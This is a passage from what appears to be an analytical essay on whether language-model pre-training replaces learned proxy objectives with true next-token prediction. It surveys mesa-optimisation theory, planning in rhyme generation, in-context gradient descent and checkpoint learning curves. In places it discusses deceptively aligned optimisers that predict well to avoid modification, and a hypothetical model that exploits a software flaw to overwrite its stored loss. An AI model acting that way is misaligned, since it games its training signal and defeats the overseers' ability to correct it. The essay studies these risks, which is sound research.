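More steps on the same kind of text give gradient descent more time to reduce losses that already occur on that text. In the maze example, another million mazes in which every door is red would not correct the agent that seeks red things. Training on one maze with a blue door could start to correct it, although a single small update might not be enough. Rarity matters for language models too. If a proxy adds 10 bits of loss on one token in every ten million, it raises the average loss by only a millionth of a bit. Training may end before such a small difference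 has much effect.

A larger model can represent more algorithms, including better predictors. This should make approximate alignment less common, but Hubinger and colleagues also expect larger capacity to make learned optimisers more likely. A larger model also has more room to keep a proxy and add exceptions wherever the proxy predicts badly, so it can predict well without having prediction as its objective.

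More varied text can supply distinguishing examples. Hubinger and colleagues discuss an extreme version, adversarial training, in which developers select situations from a very wide range to expose wrong objectives. For training to favour the base objective, every more reachable objective must disagree with it in some situation, and the training must reward the network for following the base objective there. They model reachability by the length of an objective's description in bits. There are

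$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{n-1} = 2^n - 1$$

possible descriptions shorter than *n* bits. This means up to 1,023 shorter rivals for a 10-bit objective and more than a million for a 20-bit one. One well-chosen text could eliminate many rivals at once, so the number of examples required may be much smaller. Still, the calculation shows why the footnote's appeal to the simplicity of the prediction task matters. The shorter the description of prediction, the fewer shorter proxies the training text has to rule out. Ordinary pre-training text is varied, but nobody selects it to separate prediction from every proxy.

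### What could take the proxy's place

The premise that prediction replaces the proxy has the least support of the four. Even if training removes all the extra loss, several other changes could explain the improvement.

The network might acquire a finer proxy, such as producing sentences that are typical of their subject instead of sentences that are only grammatical. After "The professor will", it would then favour "teach". If it gives "teach" a probability of 0.97 and each of the other grammatical verbs 0.01, its excess loss is 0.19 bits. The excess loss was 5.47 bits when it gave the 0.97 to "cook", which is just as grammatical. The new proxy removes almost all of the excess loss, but it still differs from prediction, since a good predictor would favour "roar" in a children's story about a professor who has turned into a lion.

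A network could also learn a bundle of proxies. It could score each token for grammar, relevance to the topic and similarity to the author's style, then add the scores with different weights. Gradient descent could tune the weights and add further scores wherever the predictions were poor. Hubinger and colleagues describe human motivation similarly: evolution selected for reproductive success, but people care about food, resources, community and mating. They warn that their comparison with evolution would not withstand close scrutiny, but it illustrates how a selection process can improve results by accumulating proxies without ever instilling the objective it selects for. The difference from prediction would matter little if the bundle matched the true probabilities on all possible text, but if it matched them only on the training text, it could fail elsewhere. For example, weights that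 suit edited articles would overvalue correct grammar in an essay by a language learner.

Training might also patch in an exception, like the fixed correction that moves 1 percent of the probability to wrong verb forms. Hubinger and colleagues warn that updates do not necessarily make a learned optimiser more aligned. In their example, an optimiser reveals its different objective by acting on it, and the resulting update improves its planning enough that it no longer makes detectable mistakes. A patch to a language model could be much simpler. Once the patch has removed the extra loss, that loss can no longer cause training to change the objective.

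Patches take up more parameters than a general mechanism for prediction if a network needs enough of them. For example, if each patch takes up 1,000 parameters and the general mechanism takes up a million, patches take up more once there are over 1,000 kinds of exception. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour compressed solutions when a model's size limits its performance, which gives prediction an advantage on sufficiently varied text. But this advantage comes from inductive bias, and it shrinks when the network has parameters to spare.

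### The exchange under "Partial Agency"

The same question had come up in the comments on Demski's 2019 post *Partial Agency*. The post tried to explain why training a predictor makes its beliefs fit the world, instead of making the world fit its beliefs. Suppose a network's answer to one question could make a later question easier. Training does not specifically reward the part of the network that produced the earlier answer for the later gain, and it penalises any accuracy lost in the earlier answer. Manipulating future questions is therefore hard to learn through this training.

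The commenter Wei Dai replied that a model might instead manipulate the score for its current answer. Training could produce a learned optimiser whose objective is to minimise the number in the memory location that holds the loss. Such a model would give good answers to a very wide range of questions, since that is usually the easiest way to keep the number low. Once it had learned enough about the computer, it might output a string that exploited a software flaw and overwrote the number. Dai credited Alex Turner with first raising this concern.

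A reply accepted that this was possible but called it very unlikely. Evan Hubinger probably wrote it, since it uses the same evolutionary comparison as the 2019 paper. The reply's author expected learned optimisers to have proxies that are simple, fast and easy to specify from their inputs. Pain is such a proxy for animals, but the spread of DNA is not, because specifying it requires a complex model of the world. An objective about a memory location would likewise require a complex model of the computer.

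Dai asked whether continued training with enough computing power would eventually replace those simpler proxies with the objective of minimising the stored loss. Dai reasoned that, if the training data were diverse enough, a model with a simple proxy would do worse than one that cared about the stored loss. This closely resembles the argument Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues made in 2023, but it leads to a different objective. It supports the premise that training removes proxies that raise the loss, but gives reason to doubt that prediction replaces them. Unless the model tampers with the computer, minimising the stored loss and predicting the next token favour the same outputs, so the loss doesn't distinguish the two objectives. The outcome therefore depends on inductive bias, and the reply's point about complexity favours prediction.

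Another commenter described how a model could start with the right objective and then lose it. Suppose a question-answering system has the goal of giving accurate answers. It then learns that the accurate answer always matches the training label stored in its computer's memory, and its goal gradually shifts to giving the stored label. If training continued and some labels were wrong, the new goal would fit the training signal better than the original one. That advantage largely disappears in pre-training, where both goals fit equally well because the correct answer is by definition the next token in the text, typos included.

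Dai also suspected that a deceptively aligned optimiser might arise before training had replaced the simple proxies. It would predict well to avoid modification, so its predictions would no longer reveal its goal, and training would put little pressure on that goal to change. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a race between parameter updates correcting the optimiser's objective and the optimiser learning enough about the base objective to behave as though it shared it. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider a similar sequence, in which a model develops proxies and then becomes deceptive once its understanding of the training objective outpaces the improvement of its proxies. They think this is less likely when the training objective is as simple as prediction, because the proxies need less improvement to match it.

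*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) goes further and rejects six reasons to think that advanced systems trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including the 2019 argument for deceptive alignment. The claim that such systems could cause extinction is much stronger than the claim that a proxy survives training, since a surviving proxy might only make a model favour correct grammar too much.

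## Whether trained predictors contain an optimiser, and what it optimises

The argument that training replaces proxies with prediction holds only if the model has an internal objective to replace. Whether it has one depends on what the network computes and on how strictly we define "optimiser".

### What counts as an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it runs an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. Demski objects in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that "search" has no clear boundary. At one extreme, a program tries every possible strategy by brute force. Heuristic searches skip unpromising options, and methods such as Newton's exploit the structure of the problem but still repeat a step many times. Calculus can find an optimum without repetition. A decision tree computes very little, and a lookup table only retrieves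 a stored answer. Demski sees no need to draw a line on this continuum and would include all of it.

Demski calls a learned strategy a "mesa-controller" if it steers effectively towards an objective, whether it searches, reacts like a thermostat or relies on memorised responses. The category includes all three because Demski considers equally effective strategies equally concerning, whatever their internal algorithms. The researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that this definition covers any highly competent policy. Demski then excluded "totally myopic" strategies, roughly those that aim at nothing beyond the current answer, but did not settle on an exact definition of "totally myopic".

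A language model can meet one definition without meeting the other. The grammaticality maximiser in the professor example is an optimiser under the narrow definition because it searches for the best distribution over one token, but it is not a mesa-controller because it ignores all later tokens. A network that used memorised rules to steer each sentence towards an ending that is easy to make grammatical would be a mesa-controller, even though it did no search.

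Demski also considers a criterion that a system meets if it represents its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combines the two to decide what to do. Demski argues that a system without such a representation has little reason to be systematically misaligned. It may learn one bad habit, but that gives no reason to expect a second habit that serves the same wrong goal. This criterion suits the argument about proxies best, because "replacing the objective" has a definite meaning only if some part of the network holds the objective.

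### Whether prediction rewards looking ahead

In 2020, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether next-token training would produce an internal search through possible continuations. The example given in favour was a rhymed poem about cheeses, with a line about to end in the colour of a cheese. "Orange" seems the most likely word, but it is hard to rhyme, so the poet may well have chosen "marigold" instead. A model that looked ahead would find few good ways to continue the poem after "orange" and many after "marigold", and could raise the probability of "marigold" accordingly.

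Beam search looks ahead by keeping a fixed number of partial continuations, extending each by one word, discarding all but the most probable results and repeating. If a network ran something similar internally and shifted its probabilities towards the first words of the surviving continuations, it would predict such poems better, so gradient descent would favour changes towards this kind of search.

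Suppose that "orange" and "marigold" are the only options and that poets choose "orange" 20 percent of the time. A model that predicts only from how prose writers describe cheese gives "orange" a probability of 80 percent. Its expected loss is 1.92 bits, and the lowest possible loss is 0.72 bits, so looking ahead could reduce the loss by up to 1.20 bits.

Critics replied that an ideal next-token predictor gains nothing from looking ahead. Its probability for a word *w* after a passage *c* already includes every way *f* in which the text could go on after that word:

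$$p(w \mid c) = \sum_f p(w, f \mid c)$$

The ideal predictor in the example already gives "orange" 20 percent, but no real model is ideal, and the defenders' claim was about mechanisms that training might favour while predictions are still imperfect. A more serious objection is that a model could save the 1.20 bits without looking ahead. A memorised rule that "orange" rarely ends a line of rhymed verse would save just as much and take up fewer parameters than a search. Forecasts of text also become unreliable after a few words, because people write to tell readers things they could not have guessed.

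A network that ran a beam search would have an internal objective other than prediction. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, whereas the prediction objective requires the right probability for every continuation. If the search alone determined the output, the network would put far too much probability on one word. The search could lower the loss only as one input to the final probabilities, so its objective would be a proxy that helps prediction.

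### Planned rhymes

Researchers have since looked for planning inside language models, mainly using rhyme as a test case. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model can complete a couplet. It can improvise, writing word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it can plan, representing the rhyming word in advance in a way that influences the words before it.

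In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". To trace how it chose that word, they built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

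Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording in the middle of the line as well as its ending, so that the line led up to "habit". Suppressing both words and promoting "green" had an effect only at the line break. When they inserted features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and they say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

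Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been trained further after pre-training, which might have taught it to plan. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including versions that had only been pre-trained. They took a model's average internal state at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's state at a single token at the end of a new first line. Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed at all.

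To test whether the planned rhyme also affected the words before it, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have led towards it. They also steered models towards particular answers to questions. Steering towards an answer that begins with a consonant made all 23 models write "a" more often and "an" less often before writing the answer. The effects were generally stronger in larger models and in models tuned to follow instructions, but pre-training alone produced some planning.

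How far ahead models plan is less clear. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found that planning ability increased with size in Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated information a model contains from information it uses. They first fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme word from a model's internal state at the line break. The probes did better at the line break than at the next position, most clearly in the largest models of three families. In Gemma 3, this gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

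Ma and Rui then replaced the state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of the completed lines switched to the new rhyme (95 percent confidence interval 48 to 78 percent, over five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did. Those models got the rhyme from the last word of the first line, although their states at the line break also contained it.

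This makes the results of Maar and colleagues harder to interpret, because they got their most reliable effects by changing the model's state at that last word. The change might alter a plan or just the model's representation of how the first line ended. The shift from "an" to "a" is better evidence of planning, since it shows the expected answer influencing an earlier word.

None of these experiments shows a model running a search. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented two candidate rhymes at once, which resembles a comparison of options, but features for the rhyme's sound activated both candidates directly. Lindsey and colleagues report no step that scores whole lines and picks the best. The experiments also don't identify an objective for the model as a whole, because the planned rhyme changes from poem to poem and a good predictor of verse has to anticipate rhymes anyway.

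Gemma2 9B, the model that Maar and colleagues examined most closely, also seems unlikely to contain a single general planner. Two of its attention heads, components that move information between tokens, accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads that carried rhyme information contributed little when the model answered questions.

### Small networks that fit a model as they read

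The clearest evidence of a learned optimiser comes from much smaller networks. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict sequences of vectors (lists of numbers). In the simplest task, each vector is a matrix *W* times the previous vector, plus noise. Every sequence has a new random *W*, so the network cannot memorise *W* and has to infer it from the earlier vectors in the sequence.

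The base objective is a low squared error on the next vector. Von Oswald and colleagues propose that the network achieves this by minimising a different quantity internally:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \right\|^2$$

Here $s_{t'}$ is the vector at position *t'*, and Φ is the network's estimate of *W*, which exists only in its internal states while it processes the sequence. The sum measures how badly Φ fits the transitions up to the current position *t*, so it leaves out the next vector, which the network hasn't yet received.

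The calculation has three stages:

1. An early layer copies each vector to the following position, so that every position holds a "before" and an "after".
2. Later layers adjust Φ by gradient descent on $L_t$.
3. The network multiplies the current vector by Φ to predict the next one.

For example, the sequence of single numbers 1, 2, 4 gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). If Φ starts at zero, the slope of $L_t$ is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. A step of size 0.2 moves Φ to 2, and the network predicts 2 × 4 = 8. The network's parameters stay fixed throughout. Gradient descent during training has produced a network that runs its own gradient descent each time it reads a sequence, which Demski would call mesa-learning.

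One-layer networks with a simplified, linear form of attention learned almost exactly this procedure, with a single gradient step. In deeper linear networks, von Oswald and colleagues replaced the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with an expression that had only 16, with almost no effect on performance. They also designed a multi-step optimiser by hand, tuned it for performance rather than resemblance to transformers, and compared it with standard transformers. As sequences got longer, the prediction error of a seven-layer transformer fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the optimiser.

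*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* criticised a 2022 paper by von Oswald and others. The critique accepts the result for one linear layer, but points out that the match with gradient descent was worse for deeper and non-linear networks, and that two networks can have the same loss and make the same predictions while using different algorithms. It also objects that the 2022 networks were trained to solve regression problems, whereas GPT learned to use examples in its prompt as a by-product of predicting text. The 2023 experiments answer the last objection by training networks only to predict the next vector. For standard transformers, though, the evidence still consists mainly of similar error curves and of probes that find the expected intermediate results. Von Oswald and colleagues say that the phenomenon needs more study outside their controlled setting.

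If this account is right, these networks have an internal objective, fitting past transitions, that differs from the base objective of predicting the next vector. Fitting past transitions helps to predict the next vector because the same *W* produces both. It would stop helping if the rule changed partway through a sequence. In 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, for instance, the numbers first repeat and then start to alternate in sign. The best fit to all five transitions is Φ = (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, so the network would predict 0.2, although the new rule gives −1. Sequences like this would distinguish the two objectives, but the training data contained none, so the difference between the objectives added no loss that training could have corrected.

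Von Oswald and colleagues observed a related failure on new data. They gave trained networks a list of inputs and labels, *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂ and so on, and asked for the label of a final input. The copying layer paired all neighbours, so the network also fitted the meaningless step from each label to the next input. This made its answers worse, and at first its error rose as it saw more examples. They then tuned a separator token and placed it between the pairs, which improved the answers considerably. The network's parameters didn't change, so it still fitted past transitions in the same way, and the improvement came from the changed input rather than a new objective.

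### An optimiser that stops short

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved what training converges to in a one-layer linear transformer. Their sequences follow

$$x_{t+1} = W x_t$$

without noise. *W* is diagonal, and its entries are complex numbers of absolute value 1, so each coordinate of the vector keeps its size and rotates by a constant angle at every step. Each sequence has a new *W* and a new random starting vector $x_1$. The proof requires certain averages of products of the starting coordinates to be zero, which is the case if the coordinates are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and finite moments. (The *n*th moment of a random number is the average of its *n*th power.) It also assumes a simple diagonal arrangement of the initial parameters.

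Under these conditions, training changes only two numbers, *a* and *b*, according to

$$\frac{da}{d\tau} = b\,(c_2 - c_1 ab), \qquad \frac{db}{d\tau} = a\,(c_2 - c_1 ab)$$

where τ is training time and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that depend on the data. As with the two components in the professor example, only the product *ab* affects the output, and each number changes faster when the other is larger. Both stop changing when $ab = c_2/c_1$. For long training sequences, this value approaches

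$$ab = \frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]}$$

where *x* is a coordinate of the starting vector. The trained network then takes one gradient step from Φ = 0, with step size *ab*/(*t* − 1), on the squared error over past transitions. This is the same internal objective that von Oswald and colleagues described.

Whether one step is enough depends on the starting vectors. With a single coordinate, the step yields *ab* · *x*² times the true multiplier, so the network predicts *ab* · *x*² times the true next value. A perfect prediction needs *ab* = 1/*x*². If every sequence starts at *c* or −*c*, training sets *ab* to *c*⁴/*c*⁶ = 1/*c*², which is exactly right. If the starting sizes vary, no single value of *ab* can be right for all sequences. For vectors, the condition is that

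$$\frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2}\cdot\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} x_t x_t^{*}\, x_T \;\to\; x_T$$

for every starting vector and every *W* as the length *T* of the test sequence grows. The star denotes the conjugate transpose. Zheng and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the predictions to converge to the true next vector. It holds, for example, if the starting vector has one non-zero coordinate, which is always *c* or −*c*.

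The condition fails for the normal distribution. With variance σ², the fourth moment is 3σ⁴ and the sixth is 15σ⁶, so *ab* = 1/(5σ²). The average of *ab* · *x*² is then 1/5, so the network predicts on average one fifth of the true next value, however long the sequence it has read. Simulations with 10,000 five-dimensional sequences confirmed this, including runs that started from random parameters instead of the diagonal arrangement.

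The average combines predictions that are too small with predictions that are too large. In the single-coordinate case, the prediction is one fifth of the right size for a sequence that starts at σ and 1.8 times the right size for one that starts at 3σ. The expected squared error is 40 percent of the error from always predicting zero, whereas a perfect predictor would have no error.

Further training does not remove the extra loss in this case, because the slopes with respect to *a* and *b* are already zero. More sequences of the same kind don't help either, since the theorem already averages over the whole distribution. The internal objective does not cause the extra loss. The true *W* fits every past transition perfectly, so in the single-coordinate case a network that fully minimised its internal objective would also predict perfectly. This network falls short because it takes only one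 step and cannot adapt the size of that step to the sequence. The remedy is a larger network that minimises the same objective more effectively, since more layers allow more steps. The deeper networks in the experiments by von Oswald and colleagues did predict better.

Zheng and colleagues also examined sequences that always start with a vector of ones, which violates their first condition on the data. They proved that training on these sequences generally doesn't produce a network that runs plain gradient descent on the past errors. The choice of data can therefore determine which algorithm a network learns, even when the architecture and loss are the same.

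### Many shallow patterns

The one-step procedure also has a description that mentions no objective. If Φ starts at zero and the step size is η, the prediction is

$$\eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\,(s_{t'} \cdot s_t)$$

The network compares the current vector with each earlier one and adds up what followed each one, weighted by similarity. This is a kind of lookup, and some researchers think large language models consist mostly of such operations.

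A commenter on the post *Inner Misalignment in "Simulator" LLMs* tentatively describes LLMs as a "fuzzy key-value lookup table" of mostly shallow patterns. Each pattern that matches the text adds a prediction to a running total, which determines the output. On this view, the model contains no single objective. The thread also cites the logit lens, a technique that turns a model's intermediate states into token probabilities with a single linear transformation. If the states are already so close to predictions, the model seems less likely to contain a separate search whose results need translating into tokens.

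Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic fits this picture well. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One estimates the sum, while another uses the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. The feature for this fact was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where adding a journal's volume number to the year before its founding gives the year of publication. A simple pattern can evidently be useful in very different contexts without any search or overall goal.

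A reply in the same thread argues that the logit lens doesn't rule out a more complex process, since each layer could carry out one step of it and also convert the result into a prediction. The networks of von Oswald and colleagues appear to work this way. Probes read the next vector more accurately from each successive layer, as expected if every layer improved the fit. Lookup is also a poor explanation of their networks with several layers. On the same data, a method that retrieves what followed the most similar earlier vectors got worse as the vectors got longer, while fitting *W* by least squares was barely affected.

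The thread's opinions on larger models are guesses. One commenter is over 90 percent confident that training tends towards some weakly defined form of learned optimisation, but 75 percent confident that it does not tend towards agents with goals in models like GPT before fine-tuning. The first estimate is easy to accept under Demski's broader definition, but the argument about proxies requires something closer to an agent with goals, with an objective that training could replace.

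Demski's remark about systematic misalignment suggests a way to test for such an objective. A model that optimised grammaticality should overestimate the probability of correct grammar in learners' essays, text messages and transcripts of speech. A model that had instead learned a collection of patterns might do so in the essays but not in the messages, because training can correct each pattern separately. Finding the same bias everywhere would not show which kind of model it was, since a model trained mostly on edited prose might have learned that bias in many separate patterns.

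## Proxies that raise the training loss: what language models learn first and what they correct later

Researchers can find out which regularities a model's predictions follow without knowing whether the model has an objective. They save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and test each one on the same text. If relying on a simple regularity raises the loss and further training corrects this, later checkpoints should rely on it less.

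### Word frequencies and short sequences

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four models with 37 to 109 million parameters. Two were transformers, GPT-2 and BERT. BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The other two were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. At about 200 checkpoints, Chang and Bergen measured how well each model predicted 611 words that children learn early.

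All four models first moved towards giving each word a probability equal to its overall frequency, regardless of context. This initially made their predictions of "lollipop" worse, because the word is so rare that a random guess over the whole vocabulary would give it a higher probability than its frequency does. The models then moved closer to bigram probabilities, which depend only on the previous token, and later moved away from those too.

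The later move away from word frequencies is important because it shows that the models relied on them too much early in training. A good predictor's outputs will resemble these frequencies to some extent, since they hold in real text too, but the resemblance was closer early in training than at the end.

Frequencies come first because gradient descent can learn them without any use of context. Suppose a network adds an adjustable number $b_w$ to the score of token *w* in every passage. With the average loss *L* in natural units, its slope is

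$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_w} = \bar{q}(w) - f(w)$$

where *f*(*w*) is the token's frequency in the training text and $\bar{q}(w)$ is the average probability that the network gives it. Every passage contributes to this slope, so the numbers for common tokens settle quickly. Using the context takes longer, since the network first needs components that detect something in it.

A network that has learned only these numbers is the best predictor that ignores the passage. Like the grammar-only predictor, it has excess loss because it lacks information, and nothing in its outputs suggests that it aims at common words. The excess is large. In Chang and Bergen's data, the bigram probabilities differed from the plain frequencies by an average KL divergence of 3.86 bits, which is roughly the loss added by ignoring the previous token.

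The same stages appear in what models write. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model five times and had it continue 100 passages at various checkpoints. After 100 steps, 99.8 percent of the tokens it produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5 percent of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". By 10,000 steps, the models generally wrote coherent sentences. Their predictions matched word frequencies most closely around step 1,000, then matched the statistics of two-, three-, four- and five-token sequences in turn.

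In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found this sequence in 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two non-transformer architectures. They also estimated the probabilities the models gave to individual words from each word's frequency, its probability given the four preceding words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. When the models relied most on frequency, these three quantities explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation, depending on the model. The share then fell, furthest in the largest models, but it never dropped below half after the first steps of training.

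Michaelov and colleagues conclude that even late checkpoints give too much weight to word frequency. But they judge this against only an estimate of each word's probability given the four words before it. Their test passages did not occur in the training data, and when a sequence is new or rare, a good predictor would also rely partly on how common the word is. Some of the remaining weight on frequency may therefore be accurate prediction.

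A different test avoids this problem. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on two kinds of artificial text. In one, each token was drawn at random according to its overall frequency, so no prediction could do better than one based on those frequencies. In the other, each draw depended only on the token before. The loss on both kinds fell until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again.

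The loss on the artificial text rose as the models began to predict the structure of real text. The second fall came from in-context learning. Late checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model predicted the artificial text better the more of it they had already read, so they were picking up its pattern from the passage itself. A good predictor should behave this way, dropping frequency as the default and returning to it when the passage gives evidence that nothing better is available. In smaller models, the loss on artificial text rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that these models have too little capacity to keep the early statistics alongside what they learn later.

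### Syntax, meaning and facts

Language models learn grammar after the crudest statistics, and BERT learns it abruptly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from three different random starting points, and each time the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Shortly afterwards, the models improved on BLiMP, a benchmark made of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not.

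To test whether the linking caused the improvement, Chen and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically connected words. The results after 100,000 steps were as follows.

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
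| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The model with the permanent reward is the closest thing in these experiments to a network with a grammatical proxy. It predicted better than the others early on but ended up much worse, with no gain in grammatical judgement. This supports the premise that pursuing such a proxy raises the loss, with two reservations. The model was rewarded for a pattern of attention, not for grammatical output. The experimenters had also written the reward into the loss, so it was part of the base objective and further training could not have removed it.

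The experiments with temporary penalties give mixed support to the premise that training removes the extra loss. A model trained normally did slightly worse than one penalised for its first 3,000 steps, apparently because the grammatical strategy had crowded out another useful one. This difference was no longer significant after longer training, as the premise would predict. But longer penalties had lasting effects. A network under the penalty settles into an alternative strategy at around step 6,000. If the penalty ended after that, the sudden growth of grammatical attention never came, and the loss stayed above that of normal training. Lifting the penalty while the network was switching strategies gave the worst results. In these runs, gradient descent failed to reach an available solution with lower loss, which gives empirical support to Hubinger and colleagues' concern about reachability.

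Facts and reasoning mostly come later still. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded when ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters first passed a fixed accuracy on each of 91 small tasks during the first trillion tokens of training. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came first, followed by changing the case of letters, then changing word forms ("run" to "running"), then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last. The order was similar in every pair of models, with rank correlations from 0.64 to 0.93, averaging 0.81, where 1 means an identical order.

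Liu and colleagues also built tasks out of simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 comparisons, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. So skills often build on earlier skills, as the argument from interdependence requires, but models don't always have to succeed on the parts first.

These results support the limited claim that models rely less on easily learned regularities as training continues and the loss falls. They do not show that any checkpoint had grammaticality as its objective, because a network that only ever improved at prediction would go through the same stages if grammar were more frequently useful than facts and took fewer components to learn. Chang and colleagues also warn that a model can reach the same loss on a token at two points in training through different internal processes,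 for instance by relying on frequency first and reasoning later.

### Gaps that narrow, persist or widen

An average loss can hide a proxy that does harm only on some kinds of text. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, therefore measured how the differences between kinds of text change with scale. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations per model. For each kind of text they assumed that the error *E* falls as a power of the computation *F*, so that *E*(*F*) = α*F*^(−β). The relative error is then

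$$G(F) = \frac{E_{\text{treatment}}(F)}{E_{\text{baseline}}(F)} = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}, \qquad \Delta\beta = \beta_{\text{baseline}} - \beta_{\text{treatment}}$$

The baseline is the kind of text on which models normally do best, and the treatment is the kind under study. γ reflects the initial gap between them. The gap narrows if Δβ is negative, because the model is improving faster on the treatment, and widens if Δβ is positive, even though the model may be improving on both.

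Gaps between academic subjects narrowed with more computation. In models trained on the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, performance on humanities questions started 29 percent behind science and mathematics and came within 5 percent at the highest level of computation. In models trained on DCLM Baseline, a collection of filtered web text, the gap shrank only from 21 to 12 percent.

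With each tenfold increase in computation, the gap relative to written American English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percent for Canadian English, stayed nearly constant for Singaporean English, and widened by up to 0.9 percent for Sri Lankan English and 0.8 percent for Nigerian English. Across ten varieties, the rate of improvement correlated strongly (0.82 to 0.84) with the estimated number of English speakers online when linguists collected the test texts.

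A proxy that favoured American usage could produce widening gaps like these, but so could a shortage of Nigerian and Sri Lankan training text, which fits the correlation with online population well. The measure is also a weak test for proxies because it compares total losses without allowing for differences in the entropy of the text. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 0.70 bits per byte on American text and 0.80 on Nigerian text, and that a model's excess loss is 0.50 on both. The totals are 1.20 and 1.30, a gap of 8.3 percent. If training cuts the excess to 0.10 on both, the totals are 0.80 and 0.90, and the gap grows to 12.5 percent even though the model always predicted both varieties equally well relative to what was possible.

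Held and colleagues also looked at questionnaire answers associated with AI risks. As computation increased, models gave more probability to answers favouring self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. Answers expressing scheming or resistance to correction stayed about as likely or became less likely. Before any further training, these probabilities mainly reflect which answers a model predicts will appear in text, so they are poor evidence about its own objective.

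### Why correction slows

If a proxy survives the early stages, training corrects it more and more weakly, partly because the examples that count against it are rare. Chang and colleagues' training data contained 5.1 billion tokens, so a construction that occurs once in a billion tokens would have come up about five times in one pass. A token's frequency alone explained 76 percent of the variation in when their models learned it. In 122 cases, the models appeared to have learned a token very early even though the four tokens before it made it very improbable, but in 96 percent of these cases the prediction never became more than 5 percent better than a random guess.

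Returns also diminish on examples that are common. Suppose a writer has two words to choose from and picks the first with probability *p*, while the model gives it *p* + δ. For small δ, the excess loss in bits is approximately

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2 \ln 2 \; p(1-p)}$$

If the true probability *p* is one half, a model that assigns 60 percent has an excess loss of 0.029 bits, and one that assigns 51 percent has an excess loss of 0.0003 bits. Reducing the error δ to a tenth reduces the excess loss to about a hundredth. The gradient also shrinks, in proportion to δ. A proxy that shifts probabilities by a percentage point therefore adds very little loss, and training is slow to remove the shift.

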